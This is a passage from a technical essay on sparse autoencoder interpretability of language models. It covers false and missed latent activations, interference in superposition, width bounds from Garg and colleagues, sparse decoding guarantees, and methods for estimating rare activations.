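In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, and other directions, in the language model BERT. The top sentences from one dataset could share an obvious theme while those from another shared a different one. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so relying on its top sentences can make a complicated pattern look like a simple concept.

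Weaker activations reveal some of these mistakes. Bricken and colleagues found that many polysemantic neurons look specific in their top examples but respond to unrelated content at lower strengths. They therefore divided the activation range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. One author blindly scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons for how well the examples fitted a single explanation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. Examples from the higher intervals fitted the explanations better than those from the lower ones.

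Sampling every interval equally gives strong activations more weight than they have in the data, so a researcher has to weight each interval's precision by its share of all activations to get the overall precision. Suppose 80% of a latent's activations are weak, 15% are medium and 5% are strong, with precisions of 30%, 80% and 100% respectively. The overall precision is 41%, but someone who read only the strongest examples would put it at 100%. Fifty examples per interval are enough for a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at a precision of 80%.

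### Precision by strength

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that tracks Arabic script. Because the script has its own block of characters, a simple formula can score every token, so they could measure the latent's precision on far more text than anyone could read. Arabic tokens made up 25% of the tokens that barely activated the latent, 98% of those with an activation above 5, and 81% of all active tokens.

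Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, so at a precision of 25%, tokens with the weakest activations were still about 190 times more likely to be Arabic than a randomly chosen token. Even if every Arabic token activated the latent, the 19% of active tokens that were not Arabic would make up only about 0.03% of the data.

These percentages apply only to text with the same share of Arabic. If Arabic were a hundred times rarer and the latent otherwise behaved the same way, precision would drop from 98% to 33% for activations above 5, and from 25% to 0.3% for the weakest activations.

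Some apparent errors come from the scoring formula. For a latent that tracks DNA sequences, the formula recognised only unbroken strings of A, C, G and T. Bricken and colleagues looked at examples where the formula and the latent disagreed, and the latent was right in all but two. For instance, the formula missed DNA sequences containing spaces. The same problem affects the real Hebrew latent in their model. Many of its strong activations on other characters seem to be on spaces and punctuation, which the formula doesn't count as Hebrew. The latent's weak activations do include unrelated text, especially other languages with their own scripts.

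Precision also depends heavily on how the autoencoder was trained. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 public autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their concepts were the first letters of about 169,000 tokens, so they knew the right answer for every token. For each letter they picked the latent whose encoder weights best matched a linear probe for that letter. The averages for three Top-K autoencoders, each with about 65,000 latents, were:

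| Active latents per token | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.39 |
| 160 | 42% | 0.55 |
| 640 | 16% | 0.19 |

In the last autoencoder, the latent for one letter activated on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. These figures count any output above zero as an activation, and an autoencoder that keeps more latents also keeps weaker ones, so the figures fit the pattern of the Arabic latent. But the three autoencoders also learned different latents, and separating that effect from the effect of weaker activations would require splitting the activations by strength within each autoencoder.

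### The curve that interference predicts

Interference would also make weak activations less reliable than strong ones. In the running example, with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, the readout is around 0 for an absent feature and around 1 for a feature present at strength 1. Both have a standard deviation σ of 0.156. If the feature is present on one input in 10,000, the odds that it is present, given a readout of r, are about

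10⁻⁴ × e^((2r − 1)/(2σ²))

The exponential is the ratio between the heights of the two normal curves at r. With 400 active features, σ doubles and the odds change completely:

| Readout | Precision, 100 active features | Precision, 400 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 99.999% | 1.6% |

Real features vary in strength, which would make both curves more gradual. But the difference between the columns means that a good result for strong activations on ordinary text doesn't carry over to text with many more active features. A researcher can check for this by splitting the samples by the latent's strength and also by the length of the activation vector, as a stand-in for the number of active features. The second split follows from the formula, but the published figures for the Arabic latent don't include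 it.

### Moving to a different kind of text

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on the latents of autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. For eight of the tasks, the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes on latents often lost more accuracy on these test sets than the ordinary probes did, so at least some of the information they missed was still in the activations.

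The probes may have done poorly on the new text because they used latents that only happened to go with the right answer in the training data, or because they used sensible latents that stopped working on the new text. To test the first explanation, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks with poor results and the eight most useful latents for each. One language model described the latents, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. If irrelevant latents were the problem, a probe using only the top-ranked latent should do better on the new text than one using all eight.

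Pruning the other seven latents improved accuracy slightly on two of the three tasks. Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC rose by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether one statement follows from another. For recognising politicians, the paper gives an increase of 0.077 but concludes that pruning failed, so the figure is probably a decrease. The loss from changing the text was much larger than these gains.

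In the "living room" task, the best latent's AUC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was always less active than in English, and in French it was not active at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", fits the English examples perfectly, but the latent mostly tracks an English phrase rather than the kind of room the label describes.

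This is fairly good evidence that latents can fail to carry over, but it comes from one closely examined latent. The ranking also depended on the labels, which were not always informative. The latent with the highest AUC on the French sentences was labelled as being about laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last. Another, labelled as technical terms from computing and engineering, fell from 0.92 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. So coincidental latents played some part too.

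Some of the latents in the study had wrong labels. One identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The test data can also be wrong. Another latent seemed to activate falsely on sentences labeled grammatical, but Kantamneni and colleagues read them and found that many were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of that dataset's labels.

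### Inputs unlike the training data

To study how a latent responds to inputs much stranger than a French sentence, Zhang and colleagues treat each latent as a region, the set of all activation vectors that activate it. In a ReLU autoencoder, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it extends without limit. A long enough vector activates the latent if it has a positive overlap with the latent's encoder direction, as half of all directions do. Requiring several latents to be active at once can give a smaller region. In a Top-K autoencoder, even a single latent has a more limited region, because it must also be among the K most active latents.

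Zhang and colleagues chose combinations of latents to match known concepts while excluding artificial unseen inputs. They used numerical representations of photographs in ten classes and of Yelp reviews, not activations from a language model. When unseen inputs were given 20% of the weight in this choice, only 2.2% of them fell inside the chosen regions for photographs and 0.6% for reviews.

Excluding unseen inputs made the regions fit familiar inputs less well. As the weight on unseen inputs increased, the error on familiar photographs rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU autoencoders and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K autoencoders. The error on reviews rose much less, from 0.170 to 0.178.

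The low percentages offer limited reassurance because the unseen inputs lay along random directions. The photograph data has 768 dimensions, and a random direction in that space typically has an overlap of 0.036 with any given latent. Such a test measures typical interference and is very unlikely to find a harmful combination. Zhang and colleagues warn that random inputs may be easier to exclude than inputs near existing concepts. In their two-dimensional synthetic data, where the unseen points lay near the concepts, the trained latents made about twice as many errors as the best possible boundaries.

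### Other explanations for an unexpected activation

Suppose all three steps are complete and the Hebrew latent has activated on an English web page. Interference is one possible cause, but there are at least five others.

The label may be too narrow. For each letter and each Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that activated on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. At least 70% of the latent's tokens started with the letter in only 5% of cases. The most common result was a latent that activated on nearly all of the tokens starting with the letter, but on 2.7 times as many tokens overall as it should have. The extra tokens were far more likely than others to have the letter in second position, though the latents for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox", where the "b" comes later. Someone using the label "starts with b" would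 count all of that latent's extra tokens as false activations, although most follow a pattern.

This kind of labelling error is also easy to miss. A written rule for one of these latents scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' true proportions, which favoured rules that were too broad.

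Another possibility is a rotated basis, in which the features' directions are perpendicular but the readout points between them. In a layer of two neurons, one feature could point along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron then has a readout of 0.71 for either feature, so it looks polysemantic. Linear probes along the features' directions remove this problem completely, which they don't do in superposition.

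Neurons can also be polysemantic when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random initial weights can place features on the same neuron by chance, and that training can then strengthen the shared assignment. If 100 features each start on a randomly chosen neuron out of 1,000, about five pairs will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons are unused.

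Bricken and colleagues give a different reason why polysemantic neurons can form without superposition. Suppose a neuron helps predict the next token, and four equally common features, which never occur together, each predict a different token. If the neuron is active for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is active for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. When they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, they still found polysemantic neurons.

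The autoencoder may have learned the latent badly, as often happened on synthetic data. If a latent's readout direction is tilted only 20 degrees towards an unrelated, perpendicular feature, it reads 0.94 for its own feature and 0.34 for the other. Its strongest examples would all fit the label, but some weaker ones would come from the other feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest this kind of error as a possible reason their own latents were less consistent at low strengths.

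The last explanation is that the latent, or a group of latents, tracks a real concept that the researcher hasn't thought of. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs of latents that were active together unusually often. In one pair, one latent tracked forms of the word "add" and the other tracked verbs for sorting and arranging. The tokens that activated both were verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete", a clear concept that neither label suggests. But a language model couldn't describe a pattern for 6 of the 120 pairs they studied, including some that were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Failing to see a pattern is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

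A new concept can also activate existing latents in a consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on photographs from nine of ten classes, leaving out the tench, a fish. Combinations of the learned latents still identified tench with an F1 score of 0.80 for Top-K autoencoders, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when the training data included tench. Those activations would look unexpected to someone who knew only the latents' labels.

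### When adding a word removes latents

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tried to find out how much interference affects feature activations in real language models. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if each latent tracked one concept, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five adjectives, one at a time, and recorded which latents were active at the noun.

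Adding adjectives typically turned off 20–60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and losses tended to be higher in later layers. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If the missing latents tracked parts of the concept "shovel", their loss counts as missed activations, and negative overlaps with the added features could be the cause.

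To test this, Bolik and colleagues simulated interference. They took the activation vector for the noun and added up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions with random strengths, scaling their sum to the length of the original vector. With only positive strengths, some layers lost about as many latents as they did with real adjectives. But in the Gemma 3 models, the simulated losses were mainly in early and middle layers, while the real losses increased with depth. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the simulated losses were high whether the strengths were positive, negative or mixed, even though the real losses were similar in size across all the models. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference plausibly contributes to the losses but is not enough to explain them.

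The simulation only crudely approximates the effect of an adjective, which doesn't activate hundreds of random latents. It may also exaggerate one kind of interference. If the latent directions point even slightly the same way on average, their shared component adds up when all the strengths are positive but cancels when the signs are mixed. After 1,500 additions with strengths between 0 and 10, an average direction of length 0.03 contributes as much as all the random variation. This could explain why only positive strengths caused large losses in the Gemma models, but nobody has checked.

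Feature absorption could also explain the losses. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one, as a "yellow shovel" latent might in place of a "shovel" latent. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost latents at similar rates. In the Gemma models, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had pre-threshold values close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. These values could mean either that the feature is absent or that interference has pushed it just below the threshold. The model may also represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, in which case many of the losses aren't errors.

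### Tests that separate the causes

The autoencoder's own output cannot be used to test the readout formula by multiplying each active latent's strength by its overlap and adding up the results. The activation vector always equals the sum of the latents' contributions plus the residual, so once the residual is included, the total matches the readout whatever the cause. Subtracting a latent's direction from the activations does not test the formula either, because the readout has to fall by exactly that latent's strength times its overlap.

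The comparison becomes a real test when the strengths are measured independently. In the Hebrew example, a researcher could write six passages, each containing only one of the properties, such as chess notation. Each passage should have a readout of 0.1 before the threshold. The page with all six properties should have 0.6, and removing them one at a time should lower it to 0.5, then 0.4, and so on. The researcher would need to record the readouts before the threshold, because it turns both 0.1 and 0.4 into zero.

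Other changes to the input or the readout separate the causes further:

| Test | If many small overlaps are the cause | What a different result suggests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present each property alone | Every readout is small | One property is enough: a narrow label, or a polysemantic or badly learned latent | Prieto and colleagues ran it on word-list networks |
| Remove the properties one at a time | The readout falls in small steps | One removal causes the whole fall: as above. Any removal does: an unfamiliar concept that needs them all | Follows from the formula |
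| Swap the properties for unrelated ones with the same overlaps | The readout stays the same | The readout disappears: a narrow label or an unfamiliar concept | Follows from the formula |
| Add randomly chosen features | The spread of readouts grows with the square root of their number | No growth: interference is probably not the cause | Bolik and colleagues simulated it, counting lost latents |
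| Fit a new readout to the same layer | Some overlap remains | The error disappears: a rotated basis or a badly learned latent | Zhang and colleagues ran a version for missed activations |
| Repeat with a model trained from a different random start | Mostly different combinations cause errors | The same content activates the matching latent: a narrow label or an unfamiliar concept | Bricken and colleagues ran it in part |

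The swap is probably the most informative of these, because interference depends only on the overlaps and not on what the properties mean. It is harder to carry out than the others, perhaps because it requires reasonably accurate feature directions.

Fitting a new readout has helped explain some missed activations. Zhang and colleagues' letter latents failed to activate mainly on non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs. For the most common type of latent, a probe on the raw activations identified the first letter of 97% of the tokens the latent activated on, but only 36% of the tokens it missed. The model seems to represent the first letter of those missed words weakly, so a better autoencoder probably wouldn't help much.

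Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data and found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic latent. The second latent was more specific to Arabic at low activation strengths, which suggests that some of the first latent's weak activations were particular to its model or autoencoder. Both latents raised the probability of the same Arabic tokens, but their small effects on other tokens were mostly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues attribute those small effects to interference.

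Tests that change the text have a weakness because adding one property can change how strongly the model represents another, as with the yellow shovel. Earlier layers process the properties together. If the page with all six properties has a readout of 0.4 instead of 0.6, interference could still be the cause if some of the six features are weaker there than they were alone. Applying a separate probe for each property to the combined page would show whether their strengths had changed.

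A single large overlap is harder to identify than many small ones. If Arabic is the only other text that activates the Hebrew latent, the first two tests can't distinguish an overlap of 0.6 from a latent that tracks right-to-left scripts. If a second model's Hebrew latent also activates on Arabic, the broader label becomes more likely. It still isn't certain, because models trained on similar text may arrange their features in similar ways and so share the same overlap.

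## Proving a limit on interference

Even if tests and searches find no false activations, an untried input may still cause one. A proof could rule this out for every input that meets its assumptions. The simplest proofs need only the overlaps between features.

### Adding up the largest overlaps

Suppose at most k features are active and none has a strength above 1. Each active feature adds at most the coherence to another feature's readout, so the total interference in that readout is at most k times the coherence.

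In the running example, the largest overlap among the million random directions is about 0.11. Four active features can therefore add at most 0.44, which is below a threshold of 0.5, but five could add 0.55. If every overlap were as small as the Welch bound allows, 0.0156, up to 32 active features would be guaranteed to stay below the threshold, but an ordinary input in the example has 100.

This limit is loose because it treats every overlap as if it were the largest. For a single label, a tighter limit comes from sorting that feature's overlaps, as in the search for harmful combinations, and adding up the k largest. Adding up the k most negative overlaps gives the matching limit for missed activations. If some features can be stronger than 1, each overlap must be multiplied by the other feature's maximum strength before sorting.

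| Check | Active features covered at a threshold of 0.5 | Limit on interference at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| k times the coherence, random directions | 4 | 11 |
| k times the coherence, at the Welch bound | 32 | 1.6 |
| Sum of the k largest overlaps with one feature, random directions | 7 | 6.2 |

Checking one feature also takes less computation, a million inner products instead of 500 billion. A pair of near-duplicate features elsewhere in the layer doesn't affect it, though a single such pair pushes the coherence close to 1 and makes the first limit useless for every feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the same point about the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. It measures these dictionaries with the Babel function, which is the largest total overlap, ignoring signs, that any one direction has with k others.

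These limits can be far above the actual interference. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives limits from a dictionary's coherence and compares them with measured errors for three dictionaries, with coherences of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855. The limits were not tight, but the limit for the most coherent dictionary was up to ten times the limit for the least coherent.

Researchers often calculate overlaps between the decoder directions of an autoencoder, but a proof needs the overlaps between readout directions and feature directions, which can be completely different. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct a layer in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, all the readout directions are nearly parallel, and every readout is still accurate. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one large shared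 vector to all the feature directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the readout directions. The shared vectors barely affect any readout. If the feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one another, their proof needs about 256 times the usual width, so a trained network is unlikely to look like this. They also show that accurate readouts rule out such nearly parallel directions if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

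### Why the width has to grow with the square of k

None of the checks in the table covers the 100 active features of an ordinary input, and a better arrangement of the directions can't fix this. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for every linear readout to be within ε of its feature's true strength whenever any k or fewer features are active, at strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width proportional to k² log N is enough and that a width proportional to (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

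The proof that the first width is enough uses random directions whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its size exceeds μ to 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below N²e^(−dμ²/2). If this bound is less than 1, some set of N directions has a coherence of at most μ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps the interference below ε, and the required d then grows with k² because it grows with 1/μ².

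The number of features can grow exponentially with the layer's width. For k = 4 and ε = 0.5, the formula allows about 6 million features in 4,096 dimensions and about 56 trillion in 8,192, with an even chance that a random draw works. But raising k to 8 reduces the number in 4,096 dimensions to only 39, far fewer than the 4,096 that perpendicular directions would allow. The layer would need to be four times as wide to fit 6 million again.

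The proof that a large width is necessary works by contradiction:

1. The table of overlaps between readouts and features has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem by Alon shows that a table like this must have a high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is too small, every group of N/(4k + 1) features contains a pair with an overlap larger than ε/k in size.
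2. Draw a link between every such pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of links in a network where every group of that size contains at least one. There are so many that some readout must have large overlaps with at least 2k features.
3. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. When those k features are active together at full strength, their interference exceeds ε.

This result describes how the width grows but doesn't specify the constant factor, and it doesn't cover the running example. For a million features and an ε of 0.5, its conditions allow k of at most 36. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction minor because they are mainly interested in k around log N, which is 14 here. But the autoencoders of He and colleagues average 80 or 160 active latents.

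A cruder argument gives a numerical bound. The earlier minimum on squared overlaps implies that if every linear readout returns its own feature at full strength, at least one readout has squared overlaps with the other features that sum to at least 243. Let s be the sum of that readout's 99 largest overlaps, ignoring signs. The squares of these 99 sum to at most s². Each remaining overlap is at most s/99 in size, so the squares of the remaining overlaps sum to at most 102s². All the squares together therefore sum to at most 103s². Since they also sum to at least 243, s is at least 1.5.

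In one input, the target feature is absent and the features with positive overlaps among those 99 are active, so the readout is the sum of their overlaps. In another, the target is present at strength 1 along with the features that have negative overlaps, so the readout is 1 minus the total size of those overlaps. The positive and negative overlaps have a combined size of at least 1.5, so the readout is at least 0.5 higher when the target is absent.

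No threshold can separate these two inputs correctly. A bias or a ReLU doesn't help either, because neither can reverse the order of two readouts. Garg and colleagues prove the general version, in which features are on or off and each readout has its own threshold. The necessary width grows in the same way as before. They state the result for k below √N, though the version of Alon's theorem they rely on seems to require N above roughly 4k³. A threshold reduces false activations on ordinary inputs because their interference is usually much smaller than the signal, but in the worst case the interference is larger.

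In the running example, the cruder argument rules out a guarantee for any k above 65, which is close to √d. A guarantee for 100 active features would require at least 9,600 dimensions, and even that might not be enough. With random directions, the hundred largest overlaps with a typical feature add up to less than 0.5 only once the layer has about 620,000 dimensions, and a layer that wide would hardly need superposition to represent a million features.

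### What sparse decoding can guarantee

Nonlinear decoding needs much less width. Garg and colleagues recount theorems from compressed sensing showing that a width proportional to k log(N/k) is enough for some sets of directions. Of the combinations of strengths that reproduce the activation vector exactly, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size. If at most k features are active, this recovers every strength exactly. In the running example, k log(N/k) is about 920, so 4,096 dimensions are enough if the constant of proportionality is below about 4.4.

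As on the English web page, a sparse decoder can give the Hebrew feature a strength of zero because other active features already account for the activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls this explaining away. The decoder can still give zero when the hundred features that overlap most with Hebrew are all active and a linear readout of Hebrew gives 6.2.

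The directions have to meet stricter conditions than a single accurate readout requires. Any 2k of them must be linearly independent, because otherwise two different combinations of at most k features would produce the same activations and no decoder could tell them apart. The three directions at 120 degrees don't meet this condition. In practice the directions also have to be far from dependent, or a small error in the activations could become a large error in the strengths.

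Recovery succeeds for every combination of k features if k is less than ½(1 + 1/coherence), a condition researchers can check. Donoho and Elad (2003) and Tropp (2004) proved results of this kind, and *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) describes how they used the Babel function for the same purpose. But in the running example, this condition covers only 5 active features for random directions and 32 at the Welch bound, almost exactly what the simplest limit gives for linear readouts.

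So the large advantage of sparse decoding depends on a property that nobody can confirm from pairwise overlaps. Random directions have it with high probability, but training doesn't choose directions at random. Checking independence for k = 100 would mean examining every group of 200 directions, and a million directions form about 10⁸²⁵ such groups. One bad group is enough to show that a particular set of directions fails, but researchers have no practical way to show that a set passes.

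The theorems also assume that the decoder has the true directions and that the activation vector contains nothing else. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that learning the directions was usually the harder part, and high coherence makes it harder. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and 16 active features. All the methods did well when the directions were independent, but when the directions shared a large component, standard designs became unstable, and at typical sparsity levels more than 95% of a dictionary could go unused.

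Most sparse autoencoders don't solve a separate sparse decoding problem for each input, so the theorems about sparse decoding don't apply to them. The guarantee in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) covers a single encoder step, but it requires a sufficiently incoherent dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies an encoder that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activations before picking the next. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they are not active on the same input. This suggests that the sum of largest overlaps could also be tightened by leaving out combinations of features that can't be active together. As with the restricted pools of features considered earlier, the improvement would be small if many features could still be active in any combination.

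### Limits that hold with high probability

Most inputs are nowhere near the worst case, so a weaker promise may be enough: that large interference is improbable. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the sum of many overlaps. If k features are active at strengths of at most 1 and their directions are random, then

P(interference > t) ≤ exp(−t²d/2k)

With d = 4,096, k = 100 and t = 0.8, the exponent is −13.1 and the limit is about 2 in a million. The normal distribution gave 1.5 in 10 million. The limit is higher because it doesn't rely on an approximation.

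The probability here is over the choice of directions, for a combination of features chosen without looking at those directions, so it gives little information about the worst combination. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features out of a million, so even if only 2 in a million combinations interfere too much, about 10⁴³⁶ are harmful. To rule them all out in this way, the size of the exponent has to exceed the logarithm of the number of combinations. That logarithm grows roughly in proportion to k, and the exponent already has a k in its denominator, so the required width again grows with k². At a threshold of 0.8, the layer would need about 320,000 dimensions.

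The limit also applies to an average over features, so a few features can have false activation rates much higher than the limit. If the average rate is at most 2 in a million, then no more than about one feature in a hundred should have a rate above 2 in 10,000, but nothing stronger follows.

Correlations between features, however strong, don't by themselves break the limit. The formula holds for each fixed combination of features, so it also holds on average for any mixture of combinations. Correlations do make the errors more concentrated. If the usual features of legal text happen to form a harmful combination for the Hebrew readout, the readout will be wrong on a large share of legal documents and right almost everywhere else.

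The limit fails when the directions depend on which features occur together, as they do after training. Suppose the features that tend to be active together have an average overlap of 0.004 with the target. This is a quarter of the typical size of a random overlap, but 100 of them add 0.4 to the readout. Random variation then has to supply only the remaining 0.4, and the limit rises from 2 in a million to 4%. If instead the 100 active features form ten groups of ten, and all the features in a group point the same way, their contributions no longer cancel within a group. This divides the exponent by ten and raises the limit to 27%.

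There is some evidence of both patterns. Prieto and colleagues found that related words get similar directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that when autoencoders have more architectural freedom, latents that are active together shift towards decoder directions that reinforce each other. That result concerns latents, not the model's own features, but it is a reason not to treat the overlaps of co-active features as independent. Anyone applying the formula to a trained model should at least measure the average overlap between the target and the features that usually occur together.

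### Estimating rare events without waiting for them

If the assumptions behind a tail formula are doubtful, researchers can try to estimate the probability from the network itself. Measuring a rate of one in a million by direct testing would take millions of inputs, so several groups have looked for methods that need fewer. They have worked on rare outputs, estimating how often a certain token scores higher than all others. Estimating the rate of false activations is a problem of the same form, with a readout exceeding its threshold as the rare event.

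Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied language models with one, two and four layers and a width of 512. On eight kinds of random input, they chose tokens that the models predict with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost never find the chosen token.

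They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the output more likely, then weights the results to correct for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the output. In the more successful version of activation extrapolation, they split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent.

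Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an input that causes the rare output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often that code occurs is easy. A false activation caused by an unusual combination of features could be similarly hard to find.

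Their comparison included a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs without this correction. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it found no examples. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu suspect that the independence assumption caused these overestimates, since uncorrelated parts of an activation vector can still be large at the same time.

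Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a collection of activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, and makes copies of them with small random changes. It then repeats this, requiring the vectors to come closer each round. If a tenth of the vectors pass in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion.

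This method was less biased than the extrapolation method but less consistent from one token to another. The estimators' errors typically varied between tokens by a factor of 4 in the best cases and more than 1,000 in the worst. Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the extrapolation method scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

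They also found that a heavier-tailed distribution modeled the activations much better than the normal distribution did. For interference, this would mean the normal estimate is too low, whereas Guo and colleagues found it too high in their toy networks. The two results come from very different settings, so we can't infer from either whether the estimate is too high or too low for a feature in the middle of a large language model.

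Both of these studies still need sample inputs to fit their distributions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) uses none. It starts with an exact description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking the averages, the covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. For the same accuracy, sampling takes more computing time than the paper's best method, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was greater for rarer events.

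However, these networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. The proofs cover the average error over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Training gives a network structure that an average over random weights doesn't capture, and nobody has a mathematical description of the distribution of text.

None of these methods provides a guarantee for a language model. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. Their method can end up at activation vectors that no text produces, and the estimates apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs, in which all tokens are independent. For a feature's label, such an estimate could complement the rule of three by suggesting how far the true rate might be below the limit that the rule gives after a clean test.

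### What a guarantee for a language model still lacks

All the limits based on overlaps assume that the list of features is complete. Random gaps would matter little. If a researcher knew only a random half of the million features, the seven largest overlaps with the target would add up to 0.48 instead of 0.50. But the gaps are probably not random. In the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the autoencoders recovered mostly common features, and rare ones may well have larger overlaps. A sum over the known features is a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't limit how large the overlaps with unknown features could be.

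A guarantee also needs a limit on how many features can be active and how strong they can be. The researcher sets these limits in a toy model, but in a language model, a count from ordinary text doesn't carry over to a document written to activate as many features as possible. A monitoring system could partly avoid this problem by checking each input and not relying on the label when the number of active latents or the length of the activation vector exceeds the range the proof covers. It would still miss features that have no latent.

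The part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce is probably the biggest obstacle. In the running example, the activation vector of an ordinary input has a length of about 10. If the autoencoder accounts for 90% of its squared length, the remainder has a length of 3.2. A remainder in a random direction would change a readout by only about 0.05, but one that pointed along the readout direction would change it by 3.2, several times the threshold. To guarantee a change of less than 0.5 without knowing the direction, the autoencoder would have to account for at least 99.75% of the squared length of every such input, not just on average.

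Researchers can calculate the remainder exactly for any input they have and measure its contribution to a particular readout, but they have no limit on its size for other inputs. Shi and colleagues stress that recovery guarantees depend on the distribution of the features, as well as on the decoder and the permitted error. The remainder contains whatever the autoencoder failed to learn, so it may be largest on the unfamiliar inputs for which someone would want a guarantee.

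The theorems of Garg and colleagues apply to a single layer. Language models have dozens of layers, and later ones compute new features from the readouts of earlier ones, including their errors. A simple way to extend a limit across layers is to multiply it by the most that each layer could amplify an error. But if each of 30 layers could amplify an error by a factor of 1.5, an error of 0.0001 could grow to 19. Errors presumably grow much less than this in real networks on most inputs, but a useful proof would have to show why.

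### A plan for bounding what an explanation leaves out

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to address the last two problems together. The proposal is to adapt renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale without following every particle. For some physical systems, physicists can prove that fine details have only a small effect on large-scale measurements. Greenspan and colleagues hope to prove something similar for neural networks. A researcher would choose a behaviour to protect and keep the features that matter for it, and the theory would bound how much everything else could change that behaviour.

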